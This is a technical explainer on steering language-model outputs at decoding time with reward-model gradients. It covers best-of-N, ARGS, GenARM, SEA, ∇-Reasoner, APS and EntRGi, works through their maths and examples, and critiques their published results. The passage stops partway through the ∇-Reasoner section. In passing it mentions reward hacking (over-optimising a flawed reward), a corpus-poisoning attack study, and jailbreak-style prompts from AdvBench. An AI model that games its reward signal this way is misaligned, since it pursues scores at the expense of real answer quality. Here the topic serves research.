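# Steering language-model outputs with reward-model gradients during decoding

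## Decoding, reward models and guidance by reward scores

Reward-gradient steering methods change what a language model writes without retraining it. They use a second network, a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. Suppose a user asks whether two painkillers are safe to take together, the language model's draft begins "Yes, that is fine", and the reward model gives the draft a low score. From the score alone, a developer learns that the draft is poor and can only generate another. But because the reward model is a neural network, its score also has a derivative with respect to the tokens in its input. This derivative, the reward gradient, estimates how much the score would rise or fall if a given token had more weight at a given position, for every position in the draft and every possible token. In the painkiller draft, the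 estimates might favor "That depends" over "Yes". A steering method uses these estimates to guide generation towards a higher score, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

### From logits to text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network reads the prompt and everything written so far, and outputs one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

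p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The decoding program then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one drawn from the distribution (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Adding a number to a logit multiplies that token's weight by the exponential of the number, and much of the work on steering is about choosing what number to add. For example, raising the third logit from 0 to 2 multiplies its token's weight by about 7.4, which increases the token's probability from 9% to 42%.

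Entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses entropy to decide where to intervene, because earlier studies had found that errors and unsafe turns cluster at positions where the model is uncertain.

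### How a reward model learns to score

The usual recipe starts from comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person, or sometimes another AI model, marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard way of turning such marks into a score, the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to

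exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point means A should win 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The network itself is often a copy of a language model with one extra linear layer on top, which outputs a single number where the original would output logits.

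The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and scores for different prompts can't be meaningfully compared. The scores can also be wrong. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model on a common dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and it agreed with the human choice on only 74.58% of held-out pairs.

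Reward models learn from judgments of finished answers, so their scores also apply to finished answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward as normally covering the full completion, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) places it at the final position of the output. Nothing in the training guarantees sensible scores for half-written answers. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model trained only on complete answers may assign any value to a partial one. Their extreme case is a model that returns zero for every unfinished text and the correct score at the end. This model fits the training data perfectly but can't guide the choice of any token before the last.

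### The shared target

Reward alone makes a poor objective. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and that unrestrained maximisation can collapse a language model onto a few high-scoring answers. (Raising the score past the point where quality follows is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.) The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, the language model whose output one wants to improve. For a prompt x and answers y, the aim is to find the distribution p that maximises

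average of r(x, y) over answers from p − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. A large β keeps p close to the base model, while a small one leaves more room to chase reward. The problem has an exact solution:

p_opt(y | x) = p_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best distribution, p_opt, multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p_opt). The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when p equals p_opt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated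 reward as the evidence.

Some numbers show how much depends on β. Let the base model give a good answer with probability 0.01 and a mediocre one with probability 0.99, and let the good one score 3 points higher. At β = 2 the optimum raises the good answer to about 4%. At β = 1 it gets 17%, and at β = 0.5 it gets 80%. An answer to which the base model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. (Notation varies: some papers multiply the reward by a coefficient where Rafailov and colleagues divide by β. Here β always divides.)

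Preference training and most steering at inference time share this target. Reinforcement learning from human feedback approximates it by changing the language model's weights. Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.) does the same without a separate reward model. Steering methods try to sample from the same distribution, or one close to it, without changing the weights. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens each.

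Taking logarithms shows why derivatives are attractive here:

log p_opt(y | x) = log p_base(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the answer, so its gradient with respect to the answer is zero. That leaves the reward and a likelihood term, which penalises text that has low probability under the base model. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) build their method, SEA, on this observation in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*.

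### Steering with scores alone

One can also pursue the target using only reward scores, without gradients. The simplest such method is best-of-N, which samples N answers from the base model, scores each one with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring answer. It needs no access to the internals of either model, and the N samples can run in parallel.

Khanov and colleagues moved the scoring inside the decoding loop. Their method, ARGS, appends each of the k likeliest next tokens to the text so far, scores the result with the reward model, and adds that score, multiplied by a weight w, to the base model's value for the token. In the main experiments k was 10 and w was 1.5. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, although the same reward model did both the steering and the measuring. GPT-4, used as an external judge, rated the steered answers better or tied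 in 64.33% of comparisons. As w increased, reward rose and then fell, which Khanov and colleagues attribute to the pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of the whole answer. ARGS also takes a lot of computation, since ten candidates per token over a 128-token answer means up to 1,280 reward evaluations. It also relies on scores for unfinished text, which Rashid and colleagues warn against on the basis of their 2024 theorem.

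Several groups have therefore trained reward models to score partial text. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model, trained on the usual preference pairs, as the reward model. An answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities this model assigns to its tokens. Decoding multiplies the base model's next-token distribution by the reward model's, raised to the power 1/β, which requires one pass through each network per token. Xu and colleagues prove that for every ordinary reward function, there is one of this form that ranks answers identically and leads to the same optimum. *GenARM* also lets a 7-billion-parameter reward model guide a 70-billion-parameter base model.

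In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) also speed up decoding, using a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call. This cut the average time per generation on a summarisation dataset from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 seconds. They argue that earlier methods of scoring partial text can mislead. Suppose the base model completes one opening half the time into an answer worth 6 and half the time into one worth −6, while another opening always leads to an answer worth 4. A method that averages over completions prefers the second opening and so misses the best answer. Their model scores an opening by its best completion instead.

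This is not obviously the right correction. Under the KL-regularised optimum, the exact rule for the next token multiplies the base model's probability by a factor, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions from that point. In the example, at β = 1 the factor is 202 for the risky opening and 55 for the safe one, so the best-completion rule gives the correct choice. At β = 10 the factors are 1.19 and 1.49, and the plain average gives the correct choice. The exact rule requires a sum over all completions, which nobody can compute for real answers, and every partial-text reward model approximates it.

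### The coverage limit

Best-of-N can return only what the base model happens to produce. Yuan and colleagues put this in a formula. If a good answer has probability σ under the base model, the chance that N samples include it is

1 − (1 − σ)^N

For σ = 0.01 and N = 64, the chance of sampling the good answer at least once is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%, even though 64 is a large number of samples for a chatbot. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 samples. If σ is 0.001, the chance with 64 samples is 6%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. The required N grows in inverse proportion to the answer's probability, which can quickly become very small because it is a product over all the answer's tokens.

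Evidence on how much this hurts is mixed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled repeatedly from a coding model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. One attempt solved 15.9% of the issues and 250 attempts solved 56%, a large gain for a very simple method. Across tasks, the share of problems solved kept growing as the number of samples increased over four orders of magnitude. But if every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Instead, 44% remained unsolved, so the issues evidently varied widely in difficulty.

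In code, tests can identify a correct answer. When a reward model has to pick the answer instead, extra samples can stop helping sooner. Yuan and colleagues ran best-of-N on harmful requests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model. The share of harmful answers fell from 50.77% to 32.12% with 8 samples and 28.27% with 32, and stayed at 28.27% with 64. A lack of safe answers among the samples is probably not the whole explanation, since a reward model can also score a harmful answer above a safe one.

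Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate poor coverage from reward-model error. To measure coverage, they divide each answer's probability under a desirable distribution by its probability under the base model, then average this ratio over the desirable distribution. A larger average, C, means worse coverage. If there is a single good answer and the base model gives it probability 0.01, C is 100. They prove that, for any selection algorithm, there are cases in which the result falls short of the desirable distribution by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. With C = 100, a typical error of 0.1 and true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.25. More samples cannot remove it, because the good answers lie where the reward model has been checked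 least.

Gradient methods are meant to ease the first of these limits, the difficulty of finding a rare answer. Lin and Zhang argue that if good answers are rare in the base model's distribution, "search alone cannot recover them". Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, use terms from optimisation, calling score-only methods zeroth-order and gradient methods first-order. Scoring 64 answers gives 64 numbers, while one backward pass through the reward model on a 100-token draft, with a 100,000-token vocabulary, gives ten million, each a local estimate of how a change to the draft would affect its score. There is much less reason to expect gradients to help with the second limit, because they come from the same reward model as the scores, and where the score is wrong the gradient leads towards the error.

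### Gradient control before reward models

Gradients were used to steer text before reward models supplied them. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 with either a list of topic words or a one-layer sentiment classifier. At each token they took several gradient steps on the model's hidden activations (not its logits), with a KL penalty to keep the text fluent. Their comparison with ranking, another name for best-of-N, fits the coverage argument. Human annotators judged 11.1% of unsteered passages to be on topic, compared with 15.8% after ranking and 46.9% with gradients. For sentiment, the success rate rose from 19.3% to 41.5% with ranking, 39.6% with gradients and 73.7% with both, though gradients alone made the text much less fluent. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the difference between the topic and sentiment results to the base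 rate, since GPT-2 produces negative sentences by chance fairly often and ranking can select them. They also warned that, without the fluency controls, the gradient soon leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples".

Two methods from 2022 revised the whole text at once using Langevin dynamics, a sampling procedure that repeatedly takes a gradient step and adds a little random noise. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, applied it to the logits of every position, with constraints for fluency, required keywords and coherence with the rest of a story. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, applied it to token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a model, and used classifiers for toxicity and sentiment. They had to replace each vector with a real token's embedding after every step, because otherwise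 most of the solutions that scored best on their objective were garbled text. In 2025, general reward models replaced these guides with the arrival of SEA, which Lin and Zhang call an early attempt. ∇-Reasoner and Lin and Zhang's own method, GGRO, followed in 2026. The sentiment classifier of 2019 had about a thousand trainable parameters per attribute, whereas Lin and Zhang steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model of the same size. They report that the token-level gradients of such large general-purpose networks can be noisy or semantically inconsistent.

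## How a reward gradient reaches a discrete token

To steer generation, a developer needs to know how the reward responds to the logits, since the decoding program can adjust them. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the program picks a token, the reward model looks up that token's embedding, and the rest of the reward model turns the embeddings of the whole text into a reward. Of these four steps, only picking the token is not smooth.

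Given three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, greedy decoding picks the first. Raising the second logit to 1.5 or 1.99 doesn't change that choice, so the text and its reward stay the same. Just above 2, the output switches to the second token and the reward jumps. The reward is therefore a step function of the logits. Its derivative is zero on each step and undefined at the edges, so a program that followed the exact derivative would never change the logits. Sampling has the same problem, because once the random number is drawn, the chosen token is also a step function of the logits.

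One option is to use policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning, which avoid differentiating the choice of token. They draw tokens at random, score the results and raise the probability of tokens that scored well, so they need only the scores. Rout, Lugmayr and colleagues (2025), who mainly study image models that work with discrete tokens, object in *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* that such estimates are noisy and the feedback sparse. When they enlarged face photographs fourfold, a score-only method reached 12.1 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the original, while their gradient method reached 27.5.

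### Three ways round the choice

The reward does have a derivative with respect to the embeddings. Write e for the embedding at one position, E(k) for the embedding of token k, and ∂R/∂e for the derivative of the reward at that position. The dot product

g(k) = E(k) · ∂R/∂e

is the reward slope of token k, the rate at which the score would rise if a little of that token's embedding were added to the input. Multiplying ∂R/∂e by the embedding table gives the slopes of all tokens at once. Methods differ in where they evaluate the derivative and in what they do with the slopes.

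A toy reward with one embedding coordinate shows how each method can go wrong. Suppose token A has embedding 0, token B has embedding 1, and the reward is R(e) = 3e − 4e². Then A scores 0 and B scores −1, so A is the better token.

**Soft embeddings** replace the chosen token with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The average changes smoothly with the logits, so the gradient can reach them. But the reward model was trained on real tokens, and the average usually doesn't match any token's embedding. In the toy case, suppose B starts with a probability of 10%. The soft embedding is 0.1 and the slope there is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so gradient ascent makes B more likely. It stops at 37.5%, where the blend scores 0.56, higher than either token. The output still has to be A or B, and sampling with these probabilities gives an average reward of −0.375, worse than always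 choosing A.

**The straight-through estimator** uses a real token in the forward pass and the soft embedding in the backward pass. In code, the input to the reward model is

e_soft + stop(e_hard − e_soft)

where e_hard is the embedding of the real token and "stop" tells the program to treat the bracket as a constant when it differentiates. The two soft terms cancel, so the reward model receives a real token, but the derivative flows back as if it had received the average. Wang and colleagues use this device in ∇-Reasoner, taking the likeliest token at each position as the real one. In the toy case, choosing A gives a slope of 3, which favors B, and choosing B gives −5, which favors A. Each slope is correct at its own point. Neither equals the actual difference between the tokens, which is −1.

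**The first-order swap score** keeps every token real and estimates what would happen if one replaced another:

change in reward ≈ (E(new) − E(current)) · ∂R/∂e = g(new) − g(current)

The formula comes from HotFlip, a 2018 method for finding small edits that make a text classifier fail. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to the loss of a student model trained on another model's reasoning. Its procedure computes the score for every position and candidate token, makes the swap with the largest predicted effect, and repeats. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the approximation saves computation because it takes one backward pass for all possible swaps, while exact values would take a forward pass for each.

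### Why a swap is not a small step

A derivative describes how a function changes near the point where it is computed. In the toy case, the slope at A is 3, so the swap score predicts that changing A to B will gain 3 points, but the change actually loses 1. A tenth of the way from A to B, the prediction is good (0.30 against a true 0.26), but no token exists there. In one-hot coordinates, every swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so it covers a distance of √2 whether the new token is a synonym or nonsense.

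Lin and Zhang run into this problem when deriving their method. They adapt Langevin dynamics to tokens, scoring each candidate by half the predicted gain in the objective, minus the squared length of the move divided by 2α, where α is the step size. Since the squared length is 2 for every swap, the penalty is 1/α for any new token and zero for the current one. The formula works well only when α is very small, but then the penalty is so large that the sampler almost always keeps the current token. Lin and Zhang therefore drop the penalty and rank tokens by the gradient alone. The sampler then changes tokens, but it relies on the derivative over a distance where it may no longer hold.

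*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), a study of attacks on text retrieval, measured how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens. The best replacement ranked first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Reward models may give different rates, but for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, these figures are far better than chance. They suggest using the gradient to draw up a shortlist and the actual score to choose from it. Scoring ten candidates takes ten extra forward passes, far fewer than a full search. Both ∇-Reasoner and GGRO compare actual rewards before they keep a change.

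### From reward slopes to logits

Soft embeddings and the straight-through estimator both send the gradient back through the softmax, which alters it a great deal. Raising logit i increases its own probability at the rate p(i)(1 − p(i)) and lowers the probability of every other token j at the rate p(i)p(j). Multiplying each of these rates by the token's reward slope and adding them up gives

∂R/∂z(i) = p(i) · (g(i) − Σ p(j) g(j))

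The sum is the average slope, weighted by the current probabilities. A token's logit therefore rises if its slope is above this average and falls if it is below, by an amount proportional to the token's probability.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and reward slopes of 0, 1 and 5. The average slope is 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14, and the pushes are:

| Token | Probability | Reward slope | Slope minus average | Push on the logit |
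|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.126 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 4.86 | 0.049 |

Token 3 has by far the steepest slope but gets a smaller push than token 2, because it is nine times less likely. After one gradient step of size 1, the probabilities are 88.0%, 10.8% and 1.2%. If the slopes were the tokens' true rewards, the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 would be 34%, 9% and 56%. Repeated gradient steps do move towards token 3, but slowly at first, and a token with a probability of one in a million would start about ten thousand times more slowly. Gradients may therefore be less useful than hoped for recovering answers the base model rarely produces, because the softmax can pass on almost none of the signal even when the reward gradient strongly favours a rare token.

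If the base model is confident, every push is small. With probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001 and the same slopes, no push exceeds 0.006 in size. Wang and colleagues derive the formula to justify skipping positions where the base model is confident in ∇-Reasoner.

Adam, a standard optimiser, divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step this reduces the three pushes to their signs, so tokens 2 and 3 rise by the same amount, even though token 3's slope is five times as steep. The rescaling weakens the penalty on rare tokens, but it also amplifies tiny gradients that may be mostly noise, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has many of those.

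The learning rate and number of steps limit how far each logit can move. Wang and colleagues use AdamW, a close variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01 for 20 steps, so each logit can move by roughly 0.2 at most. Under the plain softmax, the logit gap between a 90% token and a 1% token is 4.5. These settings can therefore change which of several similarly likely tokens ranks first, but can't make a rare token the most likely. In their image experiments, Rout and colleagues run Adam for 100 steps with a learning rate of 1.0, which is enough to make almost any token the most likely, and to do a lot of damage if the gradient is wrong.

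### Diffusion language models and APS

The most direct comparison of soft embeddings with the straight-through estimator comes from diffusion language models. These models start from a row of mask symbols, one for each position in the answer, instead of writing from left to right. At every step, the network predicts a probability distribution for each masked position, the program fills in one or a few of them, and the network predicts the rest again given the new tokens. Two open models of this kind, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, fill the positions with the lowest entropy first and don't change a token once it is in place.

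Diffusion language models suit reward gradients well because they have a prediction for every position from the first step. A program can use these predictions to assemble a full-length input for the reward model, compute the gradient, and adjust the logits at all masked positions together before committing the next token. An ordinary language model has to write a complete draft before a reward model can score a whole answer.

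Rout and colleagues built Anchored Posterior Sampling (APS) for such models. The image tokens are vectors in which each coordinate is +1 or −1. APS averages these vectors under the current probabilities, takes the sign of each coordinate to recover a valid token, decodes the image and compares it with the target. The straight-through estimator carries the gradient back through the average. Another term keeps the adjusted probabilities close to the model's own predictions. APS also changes the order in which positions are filled, favoring those where the adjusted model gives the selected token a high probability.

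The APS paper also includes a small test on language. With a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, APS raised Dream's average reward on 20 questions from 1.00 to 1.38. The average score from an 8-billion-parameter judge that played no part in the steering rose from 3.75 to 4.58, a gain of 22%. That is a large effect, but the test used few questions, had no best-of-N baseline, and took both the judge and the reward model from the Qwen3 family. It also doesn't separate the effect of the gradient from that of the new filling order.

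### EntRGi: mixing soft and real tokens

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, tested the idea on a larger scale and proposed a compromise called EntRGi. They begin by naming the error in each existing approach:

- The *vocabulary error* is the distance between the reward model's input and the nearest real token embedding. Soft embeddings have this error, because the reward model's training contained no such blends.
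- The *approximation error* is the distance between the input at which the reward model computes its gradient and the soft embedding through which the gradient flows back. APS has this error, because it takes the gradient at a real token and applies it to an average.

Both errors vanish when one token has all the probability, since the average and the real token then coincide. Both tend to grow as the probabilities spread out. EntRGi sets the balance separately at each position, using a weight w equal to the entropy H divided by its maximum, log K, for a vocabulary of K tokens:

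input = (1 − w) · e_soft + w · e_hard, with w = H / log K

The gradient flows back only through the soft embedding. A weight of 0 gives the soft-embedding method and a weight of 1 gives APS. In the experiments log K is about 11, so a position with the probabilities of the earlier example (0.90, 0.09 and 0.01) has an entropy of 0.36 nats and a weight of 0.03. The reward model then receives almost exactly the average, which is close to the leading token. At an entropy of 5.5 nats the weight is 0.5, and the input lies halfway between the average and a randomly drawn token. Tejaswi and colleagues argue that real tokens matter most at uncertain positions because the reward model scores the whole sequence. The gradient at one position is useful only if the other positions hold something like text.

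They describe the result as a strict improvement on APS at every level of entropy. The approximation error shrinks by the factor w, but the vocabulary error rises from zero, and it may not be small at middling entropies, where the input is half blend and half token. The claim therefore depends on their assumption that the reward model's output degrades gradually as inputs move away from real tokens. That is plausible, but a proof about distances between embeddings can't establish it. Better support comes from an experiment in which they reversed the weighting, using real tokens where the model was confident and averages where it was not. The average reward on one prompt set fell from 2.20 to 1.79, about the level of APS.

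The main comparison used Dream-7B with a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 320 prompts from each of three benchmarks: Reward-Bench-2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench. Every method generated four answers of up to 128 tokens and kept the one with the highest reward, so best-of-N here means best of four unsteered answers against best of four steered ones. The gradient methods made three gradient steps before each new token, a number beyond which quality soon stopped improving. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter external judge, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The results below are for a sampling temperature of 0.7. (The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and higher values give more varied text.)

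| Method | Reward-Bench-2: reward | Judge | JudgeBench: reward | Judge | RM-Bench: reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 2.99 | 4.15 | 1.65 | 3.91 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Soft embeddings | 3.95 | 4.22 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| APS | 3.62 | 4.22 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 4.25 | 2.44 | 3.98 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

The gradient improves the reward model's scores, with EntRGi leading best-of-N by 0.92, 0.79 and 0.59 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.92 corresponds to winning 72% of comparisons. On the external judge's scale of 1 to 5, the leads are 0.10, 0.07 and 0.02, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03 on the individual scores. The two scales have different units, so the leads aren't directly comparable, but the improvement looks substantial in the reward model's scores, which EntRGi optimises, and very small in the judge's. On RM-Bench,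 the judge's scores may show no improvement.

The evidence for the entropy weighting itself is even weaker. Plain soft embeddings get slightly higher reward than EntRGi on Reward-Bench-2, and EntRGi's judge scores are higher than theirs by only 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02. At this temperature, soft embeddings also get higher reward than APS on all three benchmarks, which fits poorly with the view that inputs outside the vocabulary are the more serious problem.

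At a temperature of 0.1, the gradient methods score much higher than best-of-N, mostly because best-of-N needs varied samples and gets four near-copies at so low a temperature. EntRGi's reward on Reward-Bench-2 is 3.07 against 0.18 for best-of-N, and its judge score is 4.22 against 3.74. Raising the temperature to 0.7 brings best-of-N to a reward of 2.99 and a judge score of 4.15 without any gradient. EntRGi with three gradient steps also ran at about half the speed of best-of-N with the same four samples, so best-of-N could have drawn roughly eight samples in the same time.

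A better reward model helped more than a better way of passing its gradient. When Tejaswi and colleagues replaced a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model with a 4-billion-parameter one, the judge's average score for APS across the benchmarks rose from 4.00 to 4.08. Switching from APS to EntRGi added about 0.04 with either model. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N's judge score on RM-Bench was slightly higher than EntRGi's, 4.01 to 3.98.

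### What the reward model must provide

Gradient methods, unlike best-of-N, need access to the reward model's weights because the backward pass runs through every layer. They can't use a commercial service that only accepts text and returns a score.

The score must also be a differentiable function of the input embeddings. Wang and colleagues note that most reward models meet this condition. However, many of the most reliable signals are not differentiable. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one returns only right or wrong, and unit tests for code return only pass or fail, so neither gives a direction in which to change a token. This is a real limitation in mathematics and programming, where such checkers are far harder to exploit than a learned reward model. ∇-Reasoner works on mathematics problems, but its gradient comes from a Skywork reward model trained on preferences.

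Judges that reply in text block the gradient because they have to choose discrete tokens to give their verdict. Lin and Zhang evaluate answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes out a rating, and Llama Guard 3, which writes "safe" or "unsafe". Gemini's weights are also closed. Llama Guard's are public, so a developer could differentiate the probability it gives to the word "unsafe" instead of reading the word. This works if the judge answers immediately, but if it writes out its reasoning first, each token of the reasoning is another choice that blocks the gradient.

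Finally, the base model and the reward model must share a vocabulary. The base model's probabilities refer to its own tokens, so using them to average the reward model's embeddings makes sense only if both models use the same tokens. Wang and colleagues make this a requirement, which in practice limits the reward model to the base model's family. They pair Qwen with Qwen and Llama with Llama. Best-of-N avoids the problem by decoding the answer to plain text and retokenizing it for the reward model.

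Tejaswi and colleagues relax the requirement by giving every base-model token that is missing from the reward model's vocabulary an embedding of zero. The token's reward slope is then zero too, but its logit can still change because the softmax gradient depends on the difference between the token's slope and the average. If token 3 in the earlier example were missing, its slope would fall from 5 to 0 and its push would change from 0.049 to −0.001. They tested this with LLaDA, using a Llama-based reward model whose vocabulary lacks 45% of LLaDA's tokens and a Qwen-based one that lacks 55%. On Reward-Bench-2, EntRGi still reached a higher best reward than best-of-N, with 6.40 versus 5.34 for the Llama-based model and 2.80 versus 1.77 for the Qwen-based one. Those are the reward models' own scores, and Tejaswi and colleagues give no external-judge results for the mismatched pairs.

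## Three published procedures, step by step

A reward gradient provides only slopes, so a decoding program still needs rules for which positions to change, how far to follow the slopes, and how to turn the result into readable text. SEA (NeurIPS 2025), ∇-Reasoner (ICLR 2026) and GGRO (UAI 2026) use very different rules. SEA uses the gradient to revise every token of an answer at once. ∇-Reasoner and GGRO use it to propose one token at a time, and the base model writes the text that follows.

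### SEA: revising the whole answer

Yuan and colleagues use Langevin dynamics to find answers with a high sum of likelihood term and weighted reward,

log p_base(y | x) + α · r(x, y)

where α stands for 1/β. The steps are:

1. The base model writes a complete answer, and the program saves the logits from every position. In the main experiments it does this four times and runs a separate chain from each answer.
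2. The program takes the top token at each position and feeds the text to both networks. The straight-through estimator lets the gradient reach the logits.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient of the sum with respect to the logits at all positions.
4. The program moves the logits along this gradient and adds a little random noise. The Adam optimiser sets the size of each move.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually for several dozen rounds.
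6. The program turns the final logits into tokens. At each position, it considers only the k tokens that the base model ranks highest.
7. The base model receives this text with an instruction to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences. Its rewritten version is the output.

The paper's printed update has the wrong sign. It subtracts the gradient of the sum, which would lower both the likelihood and the reward. The reward rises over the iterations in the paper's plots, so the program evidently adds the gradient.

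Yuan and colleagues give the reward a lot of weight by setting 1/α to 0.1, so one point of reward counts for as much as 10 nats of log-likelihood. At the exact optimum, a one-point lead in reward would multiply an answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The likelihood term can still rule out gibberish, because an absurd token can lower the log-likelihood by more than 10 nats, but it does little to keep the answer close to what the base model would normally write.

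Other settings depend on the task. For AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the learning rate is 0.1 and k is 10. For the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH, the learning rate is 0.01 and k is 1,000. With Adam, 50 steps at 0.1 can move a logit by about 5, enough to make a token with a probability of 1% more likely than one with 90%. In mathematics, where the reward levelled off after about 80 steps, a logit can move by only about 0.8. SEA can therefore rewrite answers to harmful requests almost freely but changes mathematical solutions much less.

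The shortlist of k tokens limits this freedom. With k at 10, a token outside the base model's ten most likely can't enter the draft, however large its reward gradient. Ten options at each of 100 positions still allow 10^100 possible drafts, so SEA can combine fairly ordinary tokens into answers that sampling would almost never produce.

SEA works on all positions together, so it can change the start of an answer in response to what comes later. Left-to-right decoding fixes the first token before generating the rest. In one example, Yuan and colleagues used an attack prompt that pushes the model to begin with "Sure". Over the iterations, the probability of "However" at the first position rose from 0.02% to 0.26%, which is still small but was the largest increase of any token.

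Changing all positions together also causes errors. The gradient at each position estimates the effect of changing that token while the others stay the same. Suppose a draft contains "It is safe" and the reward model scores a warning higher. Replacing "is" with "isn't" or "safe" with "unsafe" would raise the score on its own, but making both changes in the same step produces "It isn't unsafe", which means roughly what the draft already said. The next iteration can repair this because it computes a new gradient on the new text, but the steps may run out before the repairs are finished.

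The fixed length of the answer is another problem. The gradient can change the token at a position but can't add positions, so a revised answer may stop in mid-sentence or fill the remaining space with repetition. Yuan and colleagues added the final rewrite for this reason, but it misses some errors. In a sample answer about the discovery of the Higgs boson, SEA's output calls the boson "the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model", with "but" for "by". Lin and Zhang regard incoherent text as the method's main weakness, and point out that the rewrite makes output quality depend on the base model again.

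Yuan and colleagues don't state how the program chooses among the four chains. If it keeps the answer with the highest reward, SEA uses best-of-4 selection as well as the gradient, and part of its advantage over a single unsteered answer would come from that selection.

### ∇-Reasoner: a full draft for each token

Wang and colleagues designed ∇-Reasoner for mathematical reasoning, where one wrong token can spoil everything after it. The program minimises

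L = −log p_base(y | x) − λ · r(y | x)

which is the same objective as SEA's with the sign reversed and λ in place of α. Their list of settings gives no value for λ. The main difference from SEA is that ∇-Reasoner optimises a whole draft but uses only the first token of the result:

1. The base model writes a draft of the whole answer at a temperature of 0.5, and the program saves the logits.
2. The program examines the draft's first token. If the entropy there is no more than 0.25 nats, or the size of the gradient is no more than 8, it accepts the token and goes to step 6.
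3. Otherwise, it takes 20 gradient steps on the logits at every position in the draft.
4. It draws a new first token from the adjusted logits. If this matches the old one, it accepts the token and goes to step 6.
5. If the new token is different, the base model writes a new draft that starts with it. The program keeps whichever of the two drafts has the higher reward.
6. The first token of the surviving draft joins the answer, and the rest of that draft becomes the starting point for the next position. Once the base model has written eight drafts in total, the program stops steering and outputs the remainder of the current one.

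The reward model scores only complete answers here, so the method avoids the problem of scoring partial text. The limit of eight drafts allows only about seven changed tokens in an answer of up to 1,024 tokens (3,072 for the hardest problems), and the base model generates the rest.

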